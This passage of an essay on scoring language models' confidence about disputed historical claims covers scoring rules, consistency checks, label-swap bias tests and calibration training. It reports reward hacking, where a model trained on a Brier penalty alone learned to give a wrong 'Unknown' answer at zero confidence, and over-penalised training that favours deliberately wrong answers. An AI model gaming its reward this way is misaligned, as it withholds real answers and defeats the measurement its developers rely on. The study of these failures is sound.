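| Party files put the toll of China's famine above 30 million | a 70 per cent chance that the files show this | the files |
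| Provinces under lower-ranking leaders lost more people | a 70 per cent chance that a sound study finds this | published studies |
| Without Marx, Russia would have had no famine in 1932 | a degree of belief, or a forecast that 70 per cent of specialists agree | a survey, but only for the forecast |

When a model gives a percentage for a claim about Marx, its answer should make clear whether the figure is the share of historians who accept the claim or the probability that the claim is true. Otherwise readers may mistake a popular opinion among historians for a measured probability.

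### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual way to score a probability:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a claim an 80 per cent probability scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose Ruth thinks a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true. If she says 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100 per cent would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50 per cent would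 raise it to 0.25.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable aren't proper. Suppose a teacher gives Ruth as many points as the percentage she assigned to whatever proved true. If she is 70 per cent sure and says so, she can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points, but if she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, she can expect 70. Gneiting and Raftery found the same problem when they scored forecasts of air pressure. Under proper rules, the forecasts that scored best had a spread about 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as that of the raw computer predictions. Under a rule like the teacher's, the best-scoring forecast had a spread only a twentieth as wide as the raw predictions, which amounts to near certainty.

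The Brier score improves with knowledge as well as calibration, which addresses a common worry that scoring confidence will teach a model to hedge everything. If half the claims in a test are true, a model that always answers "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help users tell true claims from false ones. Its Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A model that answers 80 per cent for some claims and 20 per cent for the others, and is right about how often each group proves true, scores 0.16. A developer who reports only calibration will miss this difference.

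### Scoring a range

Death tolls call for a range. A 90 per cent interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, with a 5 per cent chance of the figure falling below it and a 5 per cent chance of it falling above. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which for a 90 per cent interval is:

interval score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the figure falls outside it

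Lower scores are better here too. The multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of a miss, so it is 20 for a 90 per cent interval and 4 for a 50 per cent interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that a forecaster who claims more certainty receives a larger penalty for the same miss.

Suppose two models give 90 per cent intervals for the death toll of the Great Leap famine, one of 15 to 55 million and the other of 30 to 35 million. Years later the government opens its files, and demographers settle on 45 million. The wide interval contains that figure, so its score is its width, 40. The narrow interval is only 5 wide, but it misses by 10 million and each million adds 20 to the score, so it scores 5 + 20 × 10 = 205.

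If the demographers had settled on 32 million instead, the narrow range would have scored 5 and the wide one still 40, so the rule doesn't always favour caution. If 32 and 45 million were the only possible results, the narrow range would be the better choice for a model that gave 32 million more than an 82.5 per cent chance. A useless range such as 0 to 100 million would score 100 in either case.

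Checking a model's ranges means testing whether they are wider where the uncertainty is greater, as well as counting how often they contain the truth. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of producing 95 per cent intervals for a long series of simulated values, and all three contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average scored worse than one with slightly wider ranges, because its ranges shrank where the uncertainty was greatest. A model could make the same mistake by giving wide ranges for well-documented massacres and narrow ones for China's famine.

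None of this works unless the question states an attribution rule.

### Why errors in death tolls should be measured as ratios

When a test covers events of very different sizes, the interval score gives the largest events most of the weight. Suppose a model gives a range of 15,000 to 55,000 deaths for a massacre that killed 45,000 people. This range has the same proportions as the range of 15 to 55 million for the famine, but its score is a thousand times smaller, so the massacre barely affects an average over both. A model could be badly wrong about a hundred massacres and still score well by being right about one famine.

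Taking logarithms of all the figures before scoring solves this, because equal ratios become equal distances. The table uses natural logarithms and a later figure of 45 million.

| 90 per cent interval | Score in millions of deaths | Score on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 55 million | 40 | 1.30 |
| 30 to 35 million | 205 | 5.18 |

The massacre would now also score 1.30. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues recommend this method for epidemics, where case numbers also vary enormously. They show that the score then measures relative error and remains proper. Rescoring real Covid-19 forecasts this way changed the ranking of the forecasting models.

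The logarithmic scale also treats understatement and exaggeration alike. If 20 million people died, estimates of 10 million and 40 million are both wrong by a factor of two, but on an ordinary scale the higher estimate's error is twice as large. Equal treatment matters because one side in this field usually suspects inflated totals while the other suspects a cover-up.

One argument for the ordinary scale is that an error of ten million deaths misrepresents far more lives than an error of ten thousand. Bosse and colleagues note that some epidemiologists want the largest outbreaks to dominate the score for that reason, and they suggest reporting scores on both scales. For a test of a model's historical knowledge, the logarithmic scale should come first, since it uses the evidence from every event. Zero has no logarithm, so events in which nobody died require a small adjustment, such as adding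 1 to every count, as Bosse and colleagues did.

### Checks that need no answer key

Contradictory answers reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that China would have had a famine in 1960 with private farms, and in a separate conversation gives a 50 per cent chance that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent but add up to 120, so at least one is wrong. Human experts contradicted themselves similarly about the Cuban missile crisis.

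*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten consistency checks to forecasts of current events. One compared a claim with its negation, another compared two wordings of the same claim, and others tested "and", "or" and "if". OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. A failure meant a contradiction about as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning an election.

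Another check compares a whole with its parts. Suppose a model gives these answers about a bad harvest in a dictatorship, each in a separate conversation:

- officials hide the bad harvest: 60 per cent
- more than a million people die if officials hide it: 80 per cent
- more than a million people die if they don't: 30 per cent

Together, these probabilities imply a 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 per cent chance of more than a million deaths. If the model answers 75 per cent when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

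Potash (2026) ran this check on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*. Each question came with a short set of invented records, such as a news source's track record, and the model had to infer something the records didn't state. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the totals implied by its answers about the parts by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gaps were considerably larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

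Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so asking again would not help.

The contradictions almost disappeared when the records supplied every number and the task was a calculation. For Gemini and Haiku, they were largest when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the claim required several linked claims to all be true. Historical explanations usually have both features. For example, "Marx's ideas led to the famine through Lenin's party and Stalin's quotas" is true only if every link is true, and the evidence for each link is verbal.

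Within every model, the average error was two to five times as large when the contradiction between answers was big as when it was small. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. Checking for contradictions is also not enough to tell which answer to keep. Gemini's direct answers were usually worse, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the totals from the parts were further off.

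A researcher can also check a model by asking for the same death toll, under the same attribution rule, in Russian and Ukrainian, and comparing the ranges. An average gap like the one Steinert and Kazenwadel found between Hebrew and Arabic would show a fault even if no one knew the true tolls. The translator has to be careful with loaded names. "Holodomor", the Ukrainian name for the famine of 1932–33, suggests to many people that the government starved Ukrainians deliberately, so a question that uses it isn't the same as one about "the famine".

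Passing all these checks doesn't make an answer true. Paleka and colleagues note that a model can pass several of them by answering 50 per cent to everything. A model that gave 99 per cent confidence to weather as the cause of every famine, and 1 per cent to every other explanation, would also pass the negation check. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Some checks are also much more informative about accuracy than others. On questions from prediction markets, failures on a check of "if" claims had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the negation check the correlation was 0.60, and on a different set of questions it was negative.

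Contradictions are therefore best used to detect when a model's percentages about Marx are unreliable, because percentages can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Swapping the labels

The most direct test for ideological bias keeps the facts of a case and changes only the label. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used countries as the labels. They wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as an attack on civilians, and gave each to seven open models twice, swapping the attacker and victim countries the second time. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its seriousness, and defend each side. The researchers set every scenario in the future so that the models could not confuse it with a real event.

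A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers on wording, seriousness, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility, and gave each pair a total score from 0 (no difference) to 15. Two long answers always differ a little, so Abboud and colleagues also tested invented countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than these comparison pairs. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. For some models, much of the gap arose because the model refused the task or disputed the premise for only one of the two countries.

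A version for ideologies could describe a government that takes 40 per cent of a harvest, bans private grain sales, exports grain and jails reporters. One prompt would label the government communist, another would label it colonial, and a third would give no label. The model would estimate how many deaths the government's policies caused. Since the facts are the same, the estimates should be about the same.

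The answers should match only if the description is complete. If it omits whether the government censored newspapers, the word "communist" is evidence that it probably did. A careful historian would take that into account, so a different answer would be a sensible inference. To prevent this, the description should include every fact that the label might otherwise suggest.

A fair model will often give different answers about two real famines. The Indian famine of 1877 followed a severe drought, whereas the Soviet harvest of 1932 could have fed the countryside, according to figures from Markevich and colleagues. British policy may well have made the Indian famine worse, but a model that gave both governments the same share of the blame just to seem balanced would be ignoring the evidence about the harvests. The model should still apply the same standard to both governments, so if it counts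 grain exports during a famine as evidence against Stalin, it should also count them against a British viceroy.

A tester can check whether a model relies on the facts or on a government's label by changing both in an invented case. If the government imports grain instead of exporting it, the share of deaths attributed to its policy should fall by about as much for a communist government as for a colonial one. If the estimate for one of them does not change, the model is basing that estimate on the label.

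The judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect. If a judge model also treats "security operation" as the neutral term for one country's attacks, it won't flag another model's use of it. To check for this, Abboud and colleagues had a second judge from another developer rescore all the answers, hid the country names from both judges for some of the pairs, and had two people rate 50 pairs. The main findings held up. Hiding the names would be a weaker safeguard for history, since a judge can identify the Great Leap Forward from backyard furnaces and communes alone. Two judge models may also agree because they were trained on the same web pages. Human raters from opposing sides are better protection, at least for a sample.

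### Training with a scoring rule

A model trained on questions with known answers usually gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Guessing can therefore raise its score but never lower it, and a lucky guess scores as much as an answer the model has good reason to be sure of.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that guessing with false confidence costs something. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, and receives:

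reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus the Brier score of the confidence

A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and −0.01 at 10 per cent. Damani and colleagues proved that a model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual probability that the answer is right.

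The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. It was 37 percentage points with the ordinary reward and 3 with the new one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 per cent with the ordinary reward and 62.1 per cent with the new one. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 34 points.

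The points for a right answer are essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small model was trained with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model learned to give a wrong answer, such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect score. The worry about hedging is justified in this extreme case.

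Even when a model gets points for right answers, too large a Brier penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of getting a question right. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With the single penalty, the honest attempt earns more, at 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. Tan and colleagues observed this problem on questions like those Damani and colleagues used, where the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on hard ones. They also worked out which rewards avoid the problem, and the single penalty is one of them.

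Later work has built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning. All these methods need a program or a judge that can mark an answer right or wrong, so they suit questions about execution figures and harvest statistics. To apply them to "Did Marxism cause the famine?", somebody would have to supply the answer, and the model would learn to be confident in that person's opinion.

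### Expert opinion as a target

A developer could instead train the model to predict what specialists think. For each claim, the training program would pick one specialist at random from a large panel and score the model's probability against that person's yes-or-no answer. If 60 of 100 historians agree that the Great Leap famine would not have happened without collective farming, the model gets its best average Brier score by answering 60 per cent. The model would learn where historians are divided, which would help readers who might otherwise see only one side.

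The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose historians who share Ruth's general outlook give a claim 90 per cent on average, and those who share Peter's give it 30. A panel with 80 of Ruth's allies and 20 of Peter's averages 78 per cent, and reversing the proportions gives 42. The two averages differ only because the panels do, so neither is a measurement of the famine. A developer should therefore publish how it chose the panel and give each school's average alongside the overall one. Readers learn more from "Specialists are split between about 30 and about 90 per cent" than from either overall average.

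Weighting specialists by their past accuracy is an imperfect solution because a track record is partly luck. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their old forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage over other forecasters grew when the team assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when the team assumed a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that specialists have career reasons to exaggerate the dangers they study.

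One proposal is for rival schools of thought to stake their reputations on bets, agreed in advance, about findings on which they expect to differ. Historians could do this with the claim that Mao's campaign against doubters prolonged the famine. Each side would say how likely it is that unopened county files show more deaths where the campaign was harsher, and how much it would change its mind if they did or did not. Once the files were opened, historians could grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which would let them test part of an otherwise endless dispute.

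### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the correct one. It scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two historians read different boxes of party files and report whether leaders knew that villagers were starving. In past cases, when one historian found that leaders knew, the other agreed 80 per cent of the time. When one found that they didn't know, the other disagreed 30 per cent of the time. The scorer turns the first historian's report into an 80 or 30 per cent forecast that the second will report that leaders knew, then calculates the forecast's Brier score from the second historian's report.

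If the first historian finds that the leaders knew and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she lies, the forecast becomes 30 per cent and her expected score rises to 0.41. Lower scores are better, so she does better by being honest, provided that the other historian is honest too.

But if both historians ignore the files and always report that the leaders knew, the forecast is always 80 per cent and always right. This gives a score of 0.04, which is better than either could expect from honest work. Language models could end up in the same position without colluding. If two models have both learned from the web that communism killed 100 million people, each predicts the other's answer very well, and the method rewards them for a figure that historians dispute.

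Some versions try to prevent this by rewarding answers that are more common than people expect. The psychologist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues ask people for their own answer and for a guess at what others will answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. This makes "no" more common than people predicted, so the method picks it. The method helps when a minority has better information and knows that it is a minority, but not when nobody has the information, as with what would have happened in Russia without Marx. Peer prediction is more promising for getting careful readings of separate documents than for settling what a doctrine caused.

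### Models that stop at a date

A modern model can't forecast the First World War from the standpoint of 1913, because its training text describes what happened next. Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on books, debates and court records from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists other such models, including the Ranke-4B models, whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946.

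A researcher could use such a model to test calibration on real historical questions. They could ask it for the chance of a general European war by 1919, a famine in India by 1920 and hundreds of other events, then score the answers against what happened. The model could also help show how foreseeable a disaster was. If a model whose training text ended in 1928 gave a high chance of famine under any government that seized peasants' grain, it would be harder to argue that Stalin's advisers couldn't have foreseen the famine.

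Keeping later information out of a model trained on old documents is difficult. Scanned books carry library stamps, later editors' notes and other modern additions. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model with a cutoff of 1930 correctly named the American president of 1936. The second stage of training can also introduce modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues built their training answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

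The models are also weak. TypewriterLM answered 43 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a modern model about half its size, so a poor forecast from it may show only that it reasons badly.

Removing hindsight doesn't remove prejudice, either. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, more than a third of them parliamentary and legal records. Male pronouns outnumbered female ones by five to one, and the model placed the word "progress" close to "dominion". Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept such biases so that scholars could study them. But a researcher who asked this model what causes famine in India would mostly get the views of those who governed India, with very little from those who starved.

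A date limit on training data also can't show what would have happened otherwise. A model trained only on text up to 1928 can estimate the chance of famine with and without forced collectivisation. The difference between the two estimates is free of hindsight, but it is still an informed guess, because no one has observed a Soviet Union without forced collectivisation.

### Whether calibration carries over

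The best evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who tested their model on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on. Its calibration error rose from 3 to 21 percentage points. The ordinarily trained model's error was 46 points, so some of the improvement in calibration carried over. But 21 points is still a large error, and could mean that the model is right 59 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the model also gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

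Those questions, about trivia, science and mathematics, had known answers. Nobody can calculate a calibration error for claims about a world without Marx, so a developer can only test how quickly calibration worsens as questions become more like these. It could train a model on recorded facts, such as execution figures, and then test it on death tolls that came to light after its training ended, new causal studies of famines, and surveys of specialists. If the error were 3 points for recorded facts, 10 for death tolls and 20 for causal studies, it would be rash to assume an error below 20 for claims about the effects of a whole doctrine.

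A model trained in this way could reasonably tell a user that it is 90 per cent confident in a range for the number of Soviet executions, because tests would support that figure. If the user asks how likely it is that Marx's ideas caused the famine of 1932, an exact "73 per cent" would seem credible because of tests on a different kind of question. The model would do better to say that specialists disagree, identify which links in the argument have good evidence, and add that no test has shown its percentages on such questions to be reliable.
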